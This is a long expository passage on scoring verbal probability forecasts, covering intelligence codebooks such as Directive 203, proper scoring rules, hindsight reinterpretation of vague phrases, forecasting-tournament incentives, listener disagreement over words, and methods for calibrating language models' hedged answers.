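The midpoint score is the repaired score plus a penalty equal to a quarter of the squared width of the word's range. The penalty is 0.0156 for "likely" and 0.0056 for "very likely". At a belief of 78%, "likely" does better than "very likely" by 0.008 under the repaired score, but its penalty is 0.010 larger, so "very likely" does better under the midpoint score.

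Mitchell and Ferro prove that every strictly proper score for ranges consists of weighted boundary charges plus an amount that depends only on the outcome and so can't influence the forecaster. The main step of the proof is about a forecaster whose belief is exactly at a boundary t. A tiny change in her belief should not make her expected loss jump, so the words on either side must give her the same expected loss. That fixes the ratio of the two charges at t to 1 − t, so only their overall size can vary.

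Ordinary scores for numerical forecasts belong to the same family. As the ranges become narrower and more numerous, the total of the penalties approaches a proper score for exact probabilities. The Brier score weights every boundary equally, while the log score gives more weight to boundaries near 0% and 100%. These weights explain the different switching points at the start of the section. A forecaster switches from one fixed reading to another when their belief reaches the weighted average of all the possible boundaries between the two. For readings of 75% and 95%, equal weights give 85%. The log score gives a boundary at 95% about four times the weight of one at 75%, raising the average to 87.2%.

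### Which codebooks allow honest scoring

A forecaster with a codebook is answering a multiple-choice question. Lambert and Shoham (2009), in *Eliciting truthful answers to multiple-choice questions*, studied the general problem, in which a respondent picks one of several answers about a future event and receives a payment that depends on her answer and on what happens. They worked out when a payment scheme can make the truthful answer her best choice.

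For a yes-or-no event, payments can make honesty the best policy if and only if each answer stands for one unbroken range of probabilities. *Strategyproof Mean Estimation from Multiple-Choice Questions*, by Kahng, Kehne and Procaccia, gives this condition as part of a plan for estimating how many applicants will accept a university's offer of admission. The university asks each applicant whether her chance of accepting is "high", "medium" or "low", and might refund part of the application fee depending on her answer and her eventual decision.

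Directive 203 passes this test, but some natural vocabularies don't. Suppose a codebook has two terms, "open" for probabilities between 30% and 70% and "clear-cut" for everything else. The difference between the expected losses of two words is a straight-line function of the forecaster's belief. If "clear-cut" has the lower expected loss at 10% and at 90%, it must also have the lower expected loss at 50%, where the correct word is "open", so no score can make the correct word the best choice at all three probabilities. The office would have to split "clear-cut" into one word for events that will probably happen and another for events that probably won't.

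Questions with more than two outcomes are harder. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, show that the beliefs assigned to the answers must form a *power diagram*. In a power diagram, each answer has a point in the space of possible beliefs and a handicap, and each belief goes to the answer with the smallest squared distance from the belief to its point, minus its handicap. The repaired Brier score produces a power diagram on a line. Each word's point is the midpoint of its range, and its handicap is the quarter of the squared width that the midpoint score wrongly left in.

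Beliefs about two outcomes lie on a line, where any set of adjoining ranges forms a power diagram, so a codebook's designers can put the boundaries wherever they like. With three outcomes they have less freedom. *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* (2017) illustrates this with sun, rain and snow. A score can reward a forecaster for honestly naming the most likely of the three, but the paper also shows a division of beliefs for which no score rewards honesty. The penalties have to be consistent. If several regions surround another one, the differences in penalty between neighbors must add up to zero around the ring, and some divisions make that impossible. An agency can avoid the problem by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each outcome.

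Even a perfect score for a codebook elicits less information than a score for numbers. *Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) defines eliciting a division of beliefs as giving the forecaster a strict incentive to report the part that contains her belief. The score does not distinguish between beliefs within the same part. If one analyst puts the chance of an event at 56% and another puts it at 79%, both write "likely" and receive the same score, which loses some accuracy.

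### Readers outside the codebook

Under the boundary rule, "likely" is the best word for a 78% belief because of how the directive defines it, whatever the client takes it to mean. The scorer has to follow the codebook, but a client may never have seen it, and in the previous section's experiments most readers didn't open one even when a link was provided.

The directive sets a higher standard. ODNI's definition of accuracy includes that the message a customer receives "should be the one the analyst intended to send". An analyst can earn the best possible expected score and still fail that standard. If she believes 78% and writes "likely", but her customer reads the word as 50%, her official score will be the same as if he had read it as 78%.

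Some clients will have a different codebook. In the NATO table that Mandel and Irwin tested, "likely" means 60–90%, so an event with an 85% chance is "likely" in that table but "very likely" in the one used in Washington. An analyst writing for both audiences can't describe that event with one word that is correct in both tables.

Insiders don't always keep to the codebook either. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, calls the scale in Directive 203 restrictive and cumbersome and thinks analysts rarely consult it. The writer recalls debates over whether something was "likely" or "very likely", and argues that the customer only needed to know it was "likely, and more than probable", although the directive gives "likely" and "probable" the same meaning.

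## Why do forecasting tournaments insist on numbers?

A codebook fixes what each word means before anyone knows the outcome. Most public forecasts have no codebook, and people often decide what the words meant only after they know what happened. This gives vague wording an unfair advantage over honest numbers.

### Readings chosen in hindsight

Suppose a commentator calls a coup "a distinct possibility". If the coup happens, he reminds everyone that he warned of it, and his audience credits him with having said 70%. If it doesn't, he points out that he only called it possible, and they settle on 20%. His Brier loss is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 in the first case and 0.2² = 0.04 in the second. If he believes the coup has probability p, he expects to lose

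0.09p + 0.04(1 − p) = 0.04 + 0.05p.

A forecaster who states the same belief as a number expects to lose p(1 − p). The phrase does better whenever

p² − 0.95p + 0.04 < 0,

which is true of every belief between about 4% and 91%. At a belief of 50%, the commentator expects to lose 0.065 and the honest forecaster 0.25. Between 20% and 70%, the phrase wins whichever way things turn out, because the audience's reading is always closer to the outcome than the honest number is.

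Using the log score doesn't help much, since the phrase still scores better than an honest number for beliefs between about 6% and 89%. Even a small shift in how the audience reads the phrase can give it an advantage. If the audience reads it as 55% after a coup and 45% otherwise, the Brier loss is 0.2025 either way, and the phrase beats an honest number for beliefs between 28% and 72%. The proof that the Brier score is proper assumes that the probability being scored, r, is the same whether or not the event happens. Here r depends on the outcome, so the proof doesn't apply.

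In *Edge Master Class 2015*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015) accuses high-status pundits of mastering "the art of appearing to go out on a limb". They describe something vivid and dramatic, but give no time frame, conditions or likelihood that would let anyone check it. Tetlock thinks this may be quite rational, because the world often surprises pundits and vague wording helps them keep their followers' trust when it does.

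Numbers can also attract unfair criticism. In the Wall Street Journal's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner recall a prediction market that gave a 75% chance that the US Supreme Court would strike down Obamacare. When the court upheld the law, a prominent columnist called the forecast wrong, although it had implied a 25% chance that the law would survive.

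Hindsight can favor even an honest forecaster. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, expect forecasters to misremember "fair chance" as a high probability if the event happened and a low one if it didn't. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, recount how President Kennedy misread the same phrase before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". He thought the odds were favorable. The general who wrote the report later said that he and his colleagues had expected people to understand "not too good". If the invasion had succeeded, the phrase would have looked like a good forecast.

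Tournaments prevent this by requiring an explicit probability for a well-defined outcome by a set date.

### What precision is worth

A tournament could in principle also close the loophole by accepting words whose meanings a codebook fixed in advance. Friedman and colleagues estimated how much accuracy forecasts would lose that way. They used 888,328 numerical forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a research team co-led by Tetlock that competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. The forecasts came from 1,832 people, who answered 380 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2015, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

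The researchers sorted the forecasts into a few ranges, replaced each number with the midpoint of its range, and scored the forecasts again. They used two ranges to represent phrases like "we judge", which mean only that something is more likely than not, and three to represent low, moderate and high confidence. The table shows the average increase in Brier loss. Superforecasters are the top 2% of performers each year.

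| Forecasters | Average Brier loss | Directive 203's seven ranges | Seven equal ranges | Three ranges | Two ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

A 562% rise from the superforecasters' 0.093 would give a loss of about 0.62, which is worse than being on the wrong side every time with only 25% and 75% to choose from. The 562% is instead an average of the percentage increases on individual questions, and easy questions can make it enormous. Someone who gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen loses 0.0004, and rounding her forecast to 25% raises that to 0.0625, more than 150 times as much. The superforecasters' median increases were 142% for two ranges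 and only 1.7% for Directive 203's ranges.

These results make a strong case against "we judge" and a fairly weak one against a seven-word codebook, at least for ordinary forecasters. But they measure only the accuracy lost by having few words. They rest on the assumption that every reader takes a word to mean the midpoint of its range, but real readers disagree. The forecasters also never chose words themselves, so the data can't show whether they would have chosen the right ones.

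Rounding sometimes helped. With seven equal ranges, the median loss for forecasts near 0% and 100% fell slightly under the Brier score and by 7.5% under the log score, because rounding moderated some overconfident forecasts. But the superforecasters' forecasts got worse in every part of the scale under the Brier score.

Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many ranges each person could use before further detail stopped improving their accuracy. The average superforecaster could use about 11. Education and numeracy didn't predict the number once the researchers accounted for forecasting skill, but an hour of training in probability and working in a team both raised it. People who answered more questions could also use more ranges, though partly because more data make small differences easier to detect. The results apply to fairly short-term forecasts, made on average 76 days before a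 question closed.

### Intelligence forecasts with numbers attached

Most intelligence agencies don't track the accuracy of their forecasts and so don't know how good they are, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021). One exception was the Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which Mandel and Barnes studied over about six years in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014). Its analysts wrote forecasts in words and added numbers in the internal versions of their reports, such as 1/10 beside "very unlikely". The finished reports left the numbers out.

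The 1,514 forecasts with numbers and clear outcomes had an average Brier loss of 0.074. Using the overall frequency as the probability for every event would have produced a loss of 0.24. About 94% of the forecasts were on the correct side of 50%, and their main fault was underconfidence. When Mandel and Barnes moved the probabilities further from 50%, for example from 75% to 90% and from 25% to 10%, the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 points to 4.6.

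In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) doubt that such scores can be compared across studies. More than half of the Canadian forecasts had a loss of 0 or 0.01, which suggests that many questions were easy, and 96% concerned events less than a year away. Experts rated the questions' difficulty only after the outcomes were known. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes translated 2,013 worded forecasts into numbers and again found good calibration with some underconfidence. They found no evidence that easy topics were the main reason. In one check, the reports' most prominent judgments, which had received the most scrutiny, were no less accurate than the rest.

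About 16% of the division's unconditional forecasts in the first study had no number because the analysts had used words like "could" or "might". Mandel and Barnes tried counting all of these as 50%, which raised the average loss to 0.097. If "could" always counts as 50%, it adds a loss of 0.25 whatever happens, and a forecaster can no longer gain by reinterpreting it in hindsight.

The Canadian record shows that the analysts' numbers were accurate, but not how their clients read the words.

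### Grading old predictions

Forecasts without numbers or a codebook are harder to grade. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, split them into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade each on a five-point scale from "true" to "false".

To guard against hindsight, graders for *Assessing Kurzweil* had to decide what vague terms such as "many" or "routinely" would have meant to a reader in 1999, and give Kurzweil no benefit of the doubt. A prediction counted only if someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it.

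When nine volunteers graded Kurzweil's predictions, 42% of their grades were "true" or "weakly true". In a separate group with nearly the same instructions, 30% were. Kurzweil had counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct in one tally (94%) and 127 of 147 in another (86%). He had divided up the predictions differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the two groups' results were much closer to each other than either was to his.

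Volunteers later graded 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, calling 24% true or weakly true and 67% false or weakly false, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*. The standard deviation of the grades for a statement averaged about one point on the five-point scale. All the graders agreed that phone calls didn't routinely include three-dimensional images. They disagreed most about the prediction that computation would be "everywhere", so that a student's lack of a computer would be "rarely an issue".

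Since Kurzweil gave no probabilities, the volunteers could only count hits, so a safe prediction that came true counted as much as a bold one. One participant in the first exercise marked "intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel" as false and the next statement, that local roads were still mostly conventional, as true.

Lehner and colleagues tried to recover probabilities from forecasts written in words. They took 237 predicted events from 14 documents, including US intelligence estimates and reports by the private firm Stratfor. For each event, at least three readers estimated the probability that the document implied, setting aside their own opinions, and the researchers averaged the estimates. Other people, who hadn't seen the documents, judged whether the events had happened.

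The readers agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.70 for the events that all three main readers rated, but one reader's probabilities averaged 71% and another's 62%. For some forecasts, both the readers and the people judging the outcomes disagreed. One estimate described Turkey as "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq. Three readers took this to imply probabilities of 70%, 30% and 50% that Turkey would eliminate it, and the two people judging the outcome disagreed about whether it had.

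Lehner and colleagues' readers estimated the probabilities for 11 of the documents after the events, so hindsight could have influenced their estimates. They read the other three in advance. Readers may also confuse what a report implies with what they believe. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* used a similar method, and its readers' estimates of what the reports implied correlated strongly with their personal forecasts. Replacing the readers with a language model wouldn't automatically remove either problem.

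### When the event is vague

A precise probability is no use if nobody can tell whether the event happened. For example, Tetlock and Gardner wrote in the Wall Street Journal that there is a more than 90% chance that other organizations will learn from the intelligence community's use of numbers, but they set no deadline and don't explain what would count as learning.

Tournaments publish resolution criteria, which state in advance what will count as a "yes". Even precise criteria can fail to match the event people want to forecast. The betting exchange Tradesports once offered a contract on whether a North Korean test missile would leave the country's airspace, and required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched a missile, but the department wouldn't confirm the details, so the contract resolved as "no". The best forecast for that contract was the probability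 of an official confirmation.

Another approach is to let judges resolve an ambiguous question as a fraction. If rain falls on 40% of a city, for instance, "it will rain in the city" could resolve as 0.4. Let y be this fraction and m the forecaster's expectation of it. Her expected Brier loss is then

(r − m)² + the variance of y,

and only the first term depends on her forecast, so she does best by stating m. The log score becomes −y log r − (1 − y) log(1 − r). Its expected value is the same formula with m in place of y, so the best forecast is again m.

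Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance of a clear "yes", a 30% chance of a clear "no" and a 10% chance that the judges will choose 0.5. She should forecast 65%. If the tournament cancels ambiguous questions instead, she should forecast 60/90, or about 67%, because her forecast counts only if the outcome is clear. Both numbers depend on how the judges are likely to behave as well as on the probability of the event. The judges shouldn't see her forecast before they choose the fraction, because the hindsight problem returns if they favor whatever she said.

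This kind of scoring has a loophole when forecasters write their own questions. Someone could describe an event so vaguely that the judges are bound to say 0.5, forecast 50%, and have a Brier loss of zero. The scorer can close the loophole by treating the question as part "yes" and part "no", with a loss of

y(1 − r)² + (1 − y)r².

This equals the ordinary squared gap plus y(1 − y). The added term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the best forecast is still m, but the vague question now adds a penalty of 0.25. The log score already works this way.

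The choice of formula can change how accurate a group appears. About 20% of the Canadian forecasts with numbers had ambiguous outcomes, usually because the analysts had described the event too loosely. Mandel and Barnes left these out of their main results. When they included them and coded the outcomes as 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, the average loss rose from 0.074 to 0.090. Under the part-"yes", part-"no" formula, it would have been roughly 0.13 or 0.14.

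### Numeric tournaments can reward dishonesty too

Under a proper score, forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting what they believe, but many tournament forecasters want to win. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, consider two people forecasting a single event, one who believes 80% and one who believes 90%. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so by her own estimate she has a 20% chance of winning. She can raise that to 80% by saying 95% instead, because she then wins if the event happens.

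The winner of a 2017 contest run by the data science site Kaggle to predict college basketball games thought this way. He modeled both the games and his rivals' likely entries, then looked for the submission with the best chance of a prize.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without chance can always make honesty strictly best. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of winning. With two contestants, each starts with a 50% chance and gains half the amount by which her Brier loss is below her rival's. For example, if the rival says 90%, a forecaster who believes the probability is 80% expects a 50.5% chance of winning if she says 80% and a 49.4% chance if she says 95%. But luck mostly decides the winner. If each event has its own lottery and the prize goes to whoever wins the most lotteries, the best forecaster becomes increasingly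 likely to win as the number of events grows. Honesty is still the best policy in that version if forecasters believe the events are independent.

Ordinary contests with more questions also reduce the temptation to distort forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a perfect forecaster competing against 30 others on five questions. Distorting her forecasts on two questions raised her chance of a top-three place from 13.5% to 17.3%. After about ten questions, she had much less to gain from distorting one of them.

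They also found that a platform can start with a proper score and accidentally make it improper. Good Judgment Open averaged a forecaster's daily Brier losses over the time a question was open, including questions that closed early. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks from now, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves as "no". If the event happens, the first two weeks' forecast r makes up the whole score. If it doesn't, that forecast makes up only 2/52 of it. Assuming she switches to 0% after two weeks, the forecaster expects to lose

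0.1(1 − r)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × r².

The expected loss is smallest at r = 0.74. An honest forecast of 10% has an expected loss of 0.081, about three times the 0.026 for saying 74%. Sempere and Lawsen point to a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, where the crowd's early forecasts looked too high in this way. They don't think the forecasters did this deliberately, but people can learn a habit that improves their scores without knowing why it works.

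Even a proper score can discourage people from answering hard questions. A forecaster with an average loss of 0.09 will worsen her average by giving any probability between 30% and 70%, whatever happens. If she can choose her questions, she may score better by skipping an uncertain one, even when she knows its exact probability. Competition also discourages people from explaining their reasoning, because rivals can use it. Sempere and Lawsen found that most forecasts on Good Judgment Open came with no comment.

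### The case for words

The usual objection to numbers is that they suggest more precision than the forecaster has. Friedman and colleagues quote Mark Lowenthal, who asks in his intelligence textbook how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, "beyond greater conviction". The US National Intelligence Council explained in 2007 that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend".

A tournament can test whether the distinction has any value. If a forecaster's 60% and 70% mean the same thing, merging them won't make her less accurate. The evidence partly supports Lowenthal. On the average question, Friedman and colleagues could detect a benefit from no more than about six ranges, and seven were too few on just 42% of questions. But their test was cautious, and the best forecasters were able to use more detail. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial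 Museum that worries about false precision can be legitimate, but that restricting forecasters to words or a few categories throws away information from the most accurate of them.

Many people also find words easier to use, but they don't have to be exact to use numbers. When Good Judgment Project forecasters could choose any whole percentage, 49% of their forecasts were multiples of ten and another 25% were other multiples of five.

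A better argument for words is that strict definitions of an event can prevent forecasters from saying what they mean, as forecasters told Lehner and colleagues. Stratfor predicted in 2006 that Iran would probably end up "backing down" over its nuclear program, meaning that it would accept something worse than it wanted. A tournament could ask whether Iran would stop enriching uranium by a certain date. That would be much easier to score, but Iran could back down without stopping enrichment, or stop for some other reason.

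## What does the score reward when listeners disagree about a word?

Forecasters who address the public usually don't give numbers, as they would in a tournament, or use a codebook that all their listeners follow. Each listener reads a forecaster's word in his own way, so a scorer has many readings to grade instead of one. The scorer could grade each reading separately and average the scores, or average the readings and grade the result. These two methods can reward different words.

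### Accuracy against agreement

Let the reading r vary from one listener to another, with average m and variance v (the square of the standard deviation). Assume that everyone settles on a reading before the outcome is known. For a listener whose reading is r, the forecaster's expected Brier loss is still (r − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term can be expanded around the average reading:

(r − p)² = (r − m)² + 2(r − m)(m − p) + (m − p)².

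Averaged over all the listeners, (r − m)² is v by definition. The middle term disappears because the gaps between individual readings and their average cancel out. The average expected loss is therefore

(m − p)² + v + p(1 − p).

Statisticians call these terms squared bias, variance and noise. The forecaster's choice of word affects the first two. She may score better with a word that is slightly wrong on average if listeners agree on what it means.

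Suppose she believes an event has an 80% chance, and half of her listeners read each phrase one way and half the other:

| | "a real chance" | "highly likely" |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 65% and 95% | 85% and 95% |
| Average reading | 80% | 90% |
| Standard deviation | 15 points | 5 points |
| Squared bias | 0 | 0.0100 |
| Variance | 0.0225 | 0.0025 |
| Expected Brier loss, averaged over listeners | 0.1825 | 0.1725 |
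| Expected Brier loss of the average reading | 0.1600 | 0.1700 |

On average, listeners read "a real chance" as exactly the right probability, but the phrase adds 0.0225 to her loss. "Highly likely" scores better because it adds only 0.0125, even though it overstates her belief by 10 points on average.

If everyone read these phrases as 80% and 90%, she should switch from one to the other at the midpoint, 85%. With disagreement, the switching point becomes

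(m₁ + m₂)/2 + (v₂ − v₁)/(2(m₂ − m₁)),

where the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the weaker and the stronger phrase. In the example this is 0.85 − 0.02/0.2 = 0.75. She should therefore say "highly likely" whenever her belief is above 75%.

Judging by the readings that Wintle and colleagues collected, the score would favor "likely" over "unlikely". "Likely" averaged 73% with a standard deviation of 13 points, and "unlikely" averaged 29% with a standard deviation of about 21. Consider a forecaster who gives a project a 29% chance of success. If she writes "success is unlikely", disagreement adds 0.043 to her loss. If she writes "failure is likely", and listeners subtract their reading from 100%, they put success at 27% on average and the added loss is only 0.017. The score therefore rewards her for describing whichever outcome she can call likely, even though the two wordings may draw attention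 to different things.

The score also favors "even chance", which most people take to mean 50%. Suppose everyone does, and a forecaster believes the probability is 65%. Her belief is closer to the average reading of "likely" than to 50%, but "likely" adds 0.0233 to her loss while "even chance" adds 0.0225, because listeners disagree about what "likely" means.

A few careless readers can make a clear phrase look contested. Kucharski removed answers more than four standard deviations from a phrase's average, partly because some people seem to have misread "highly unlikely" as "highly likely". If 95 of 100 listeners read a phrase as 10% and the other five misread it as 90%, the standard deviation is about 17 percentage points. Removing the five makes sense if the aim is to learn what the phrase normally means. But a score averaged over the audience has to include them, because they did misunderstand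 the forecast.

### Scoring the average reading

If the scorer averages the readings first, the variance drops out and the expected loss is (m − p)² + p(1 − p). "A real chance" now wins, with a loss of 0.16 against 0.17. But no listener in the example reads that phrase as 80%. Half of them think the event much less likely than the forecaster does and half think it much more likely, and these errors cancel only when the scorer averages the readings.

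Researchers who study language models often use averages of this kind. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) treat the average of several people's confidence ratings as the true meaning of a hedged answer. They list this as a limitation and suggest predicting the whole spread of ratings as a promising but difficult next step.

The average may also come from a small panel. With n listeners chosen at random, the expected loss of the panel's average reading is

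(m − p)² + v/n + p(1 − p).

The best word can then depend on the size of the panel. With one listener, "highly likely" is a better choice than "a real chance". With two, they tie, and with three or more, "a real chance" is better. A forecaster who knew the panel's size could choose her words accordingly.

The scorer can remove this effect by estimating the variance from the panel's readings (dividing by n − 1), dividing it by n, and subtracting the result from the score. Meteorologists make similar corrections when they score an ensemble, a set of alternative simulations of the same weather. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) explains that the uncorrected version of one common score rewards overconfident ensembles. The correction works only if the members behave like independent draws from the same distribution. A panel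 of colleagues who trained together wouldn't meet that condition.

### One listener who hears certainty

The log score also splits into noise, bias and variance. *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (Pfau, 2025) proves that this split works for every loss that measures the gap between a curved function and its tangent, which includes the Brier and log scores. The central reading from which bias and variance are measured depends on the loss. *Ensembling over Classifiers* (Gupta, Smith and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for the log score, this reading is found by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, undoing the logarithm, and rescaling the results to add up to one. For a yes-or-no event, this is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds.

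Readings of 65% and 95% therefore have a central reading of about 86%, not 80%, because the step from 90% to 95% is larger under the log score than the step from 65% to 70%. For the forecaster who believes 80%, "a real chance" now adds 0.097 to her expected loss, 0.012 from bias and 0.085 from disagreement. "Highly likely" is still the better choice because it adds only 0.074, of which 0.060 is from bias.

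The log and Brier scores differ much more when someone takes a word to mean certainty. If even one listener reads a word as 100% and the event doesn't happen, that listener's log loss is infinite, and so is the average. Under the log score, a forecaster with any doubt therefore can't use that word. In the health studies reviewed by Andreadis and colleagues, some people read "probable" and "very likely" as 100%, and others read "rare" and "unlikely" as 0%. With a large enough audience, the log score could rule out all four words. Under the Brier score, one listener in a hundred who reads a word as 100% would add just 0.0004 to the expected loss of a forecaster who believes 80%.

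A scorer can avoid infinite losses by capping the readings, but the cap then affects the choice of words. Suppose 95% of listeners read a word as 80%, which is the forecaster's belief, and the other 5% read it as certain. The added log loss is 0.021 if readings are capped at 99% and 0.044 if they are capped at 99.9%. Averaging the readings before scoring gives 81% and almost no added loss, which hides a misunderstanding that the log score otherwise penalizes heavily.

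### Is it a fault to favor words people agree on?

Comparing the phrases listener by listener shows the case for averaging the scores. Suppose the same half of the audience gives the higher reading to both phrases in the earlier example. These listeners read either phrase as 95%, so the choice makes no difference to them. The other half would be 15 points too low with "a real chance" but only 5 points too high with "highly likely". Choosing "highly likely" therefore leaves half the audience better informed and nobody worse informed, even though its average reading is biased.

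Lipman (2025), in *Why is Language Vague?*, makes a more general economic argument that disagreement over meaning is a pure loss. He considers a speaker and a listener who want the same thing and have a limited stock of words. He proves that a vague language, in which the speaker sometimes uses different words for the same observation, can never do better than the best precise one. The result also covers a speaker whose usage depends on something the listener can't observe.

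In one of his examples, a greeter has to pick out a traveler at an airport, knowing only one word about the traveler's height. With two other people waiting, the pair do best if one word means "above the median height" and the other "below" it. The greeter then approaches the tallest or the shortest person, depending on the word, and is right 58% of the time. In another stable arrangement, one word covers middling heights and the other covers both extremes. The second word leaves the greeter guessing between the tallest and the shortest person, and under this arrangement the greeter is right only 43% of the time overall.

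Lipman thinks vagueness must be useful and that standard models fail to capture why. Blume and Board offer one reason in *Language Barriers* (2013). If people don't know which words others can use and understand, the best way of communicating leaves some meanings uncertain, even when everyone's interests are the same. A forecaster who uses only words whose meanings everyone agrees on may have to give up distinctions that many of her listeners would have understood.

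In *Explaining vague language*, Égré and Spector (2024) give another reason, arguing that a vague word can tell a listener more than a precise one because it conveys the shape of the speaker's uncertainty. Someone might give 50% to a coin toss because she knows the coin is fair, and 50% to a tennis match because she knows nothing about the players. She can convey the difference by saying "exactly even" for the coin and "maybe" for the match. Lipman replies that this advantage depends on assuming that speakers find it burdensome to report their probabilities directly.

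No score based on a single yes-or-no outcome can strictly reward the forecaster for conveying that difference. Whatever she reports, her expected loss is p times the loss if the event happens plus 1 − p times the loss if it doesn't. If she is unsure of p, only its average value affects this sum, so the coin and the match call for the same report. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, conclude that there seems to be no loss that makes a learner honestly report a distribution over probabilities, as proper scores do for probabilities. A listener who has to act immediately doesn't need to know the difference, because only the average matters for his decision. If he could first look up the players, he would want to know how little evidence the forecaster's 50% rested on.

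A separate objection is that listeners who agree can all make the same mistake. Suppose ten embassies read the warning from the forecaster who believes 80%, and evacuation is worthwhile only above 83%. "A real chance" leads five of them to evacuate needlessly, while "highly likely" leads all ten to do so. If evacuation is worthwhile above 70%, "a real chance" leads five embassies to stay when they should evacuate, while "highly likely" leads all ten to evacuate. The Brier score ignores which threshold the embassies face. It also adds up each listener's loss separately, so it leaves out an advantage of "a real chance" if ten simultaneous evacuations would do more than ten times the harm of one, for instance by starting a panic.

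When listeners act separately, the variance term measures a real loss, and a score should include it. The case for scoring the average reading is stronger when a group pools its members' views before acting, as a committee might, because opposite errors can then cancel in the decision as well as in the score.

### When the scorer is not the audience

All of this assumes the scorer knows how the audience reads the words. If the scorer follows a codebook instead, neither the audience's average reading nor its disagreement affects the forecaster's score.

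The public often reads probability words as less extreme than official tables define them. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* summarizes experiments on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's table. Readers took words for high probabilities to mean lower probabilities than the table assigns, and words for low probabilities to mean higher ones. Some even reversed the order of the terms. Wintle and colleagues found the same pattern for "almost certainly" and "almost no chance" in the US codebook, but readings of "roughly even chance" matched the codebook almost perfectly.

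In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study in Scotland, 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 48% on average, and 112 members of the public took it to mean 50%. Both groups put "very likely" at about 72%. But individual forecasters' answers for "likely" ranged from 8% to 64%.

Suppose we score these forecasters with the American Directive 203. The directive's word for a belief of 72% is "likely", which the public reads as 50%. "Very likely" would give the public almost exactly the right number on average, but would give the forecaster a worse official score. If she follows the directive, the public's 22-point error adds about 0.05 to its average Brier loss, before counting any disagreement among listeners.

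A panel can match the audience's average readings and still favor the wrong phrase. Suppose a trained panel always reads "a real chance" as 80% and "highly likely" as 90%. Those are the audience's averages in the first example, but because the panel's readings don't vary, its score favors "a real chance", while "highly likely" serves the audience better. Scores from a single simulated listener whose readings never vary would have the same effect on a model trained on them.

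A scorer who can reach the audience has a simple remedy. For each forecast, the scorer can pick one listener at random, ask for their reading before the outcome is known, and score that reading. The expected score is exactly the average of all the listeners' scores. Any one score would be noisy, but the noise would average out over many forecasts.

### A method that models the spread

*Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) represents the meaning of phrases used by radiologists and language models as whole distributions of probabilities.

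*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from single phrases to whole answers. It describes how readers perceive an answer's confidence with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The distribution has a mean m, which is the average reading, and a *concentration* c, which is higher when readers agree more. Its variance is m(1 − m)/(c + 1), so for an average reading of 90%, a concentration of 10 gives a standard deviation of 9 points.

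Their method rewrites a language model's answer so that it sounds as confident as it should:

1. Estimate how confident the model is. One option is to ask the question 20 times and count how many answers share the most common meaning. Others use the probabilities of the tokens or the confidence that the answer's wording conveys.
2. Correct the average. On the first 30% of each set of questions, the researchers fit a curve that converts the estimated confidence into the chance of being right. They leave the concentration alone, because they see no natural target for it.
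3. Find suitable hedges. A prepared list gives a Beta distribution for each phrase. The program selects the 30 phrases with the closest means, then the five whose whole distributions match best.
4. Ask a language model to rewrite the answer using those hedges as a guide.

To build the list, the researchers had a model insert each phrase into 20 sentences based on statements that nobody could check, such as "The neighbour is home." Three small language models then rated how confident each sentence sounded, three times each, giving up to 180 ratings per phrase. The same three models also judged the original and rewritten answers.

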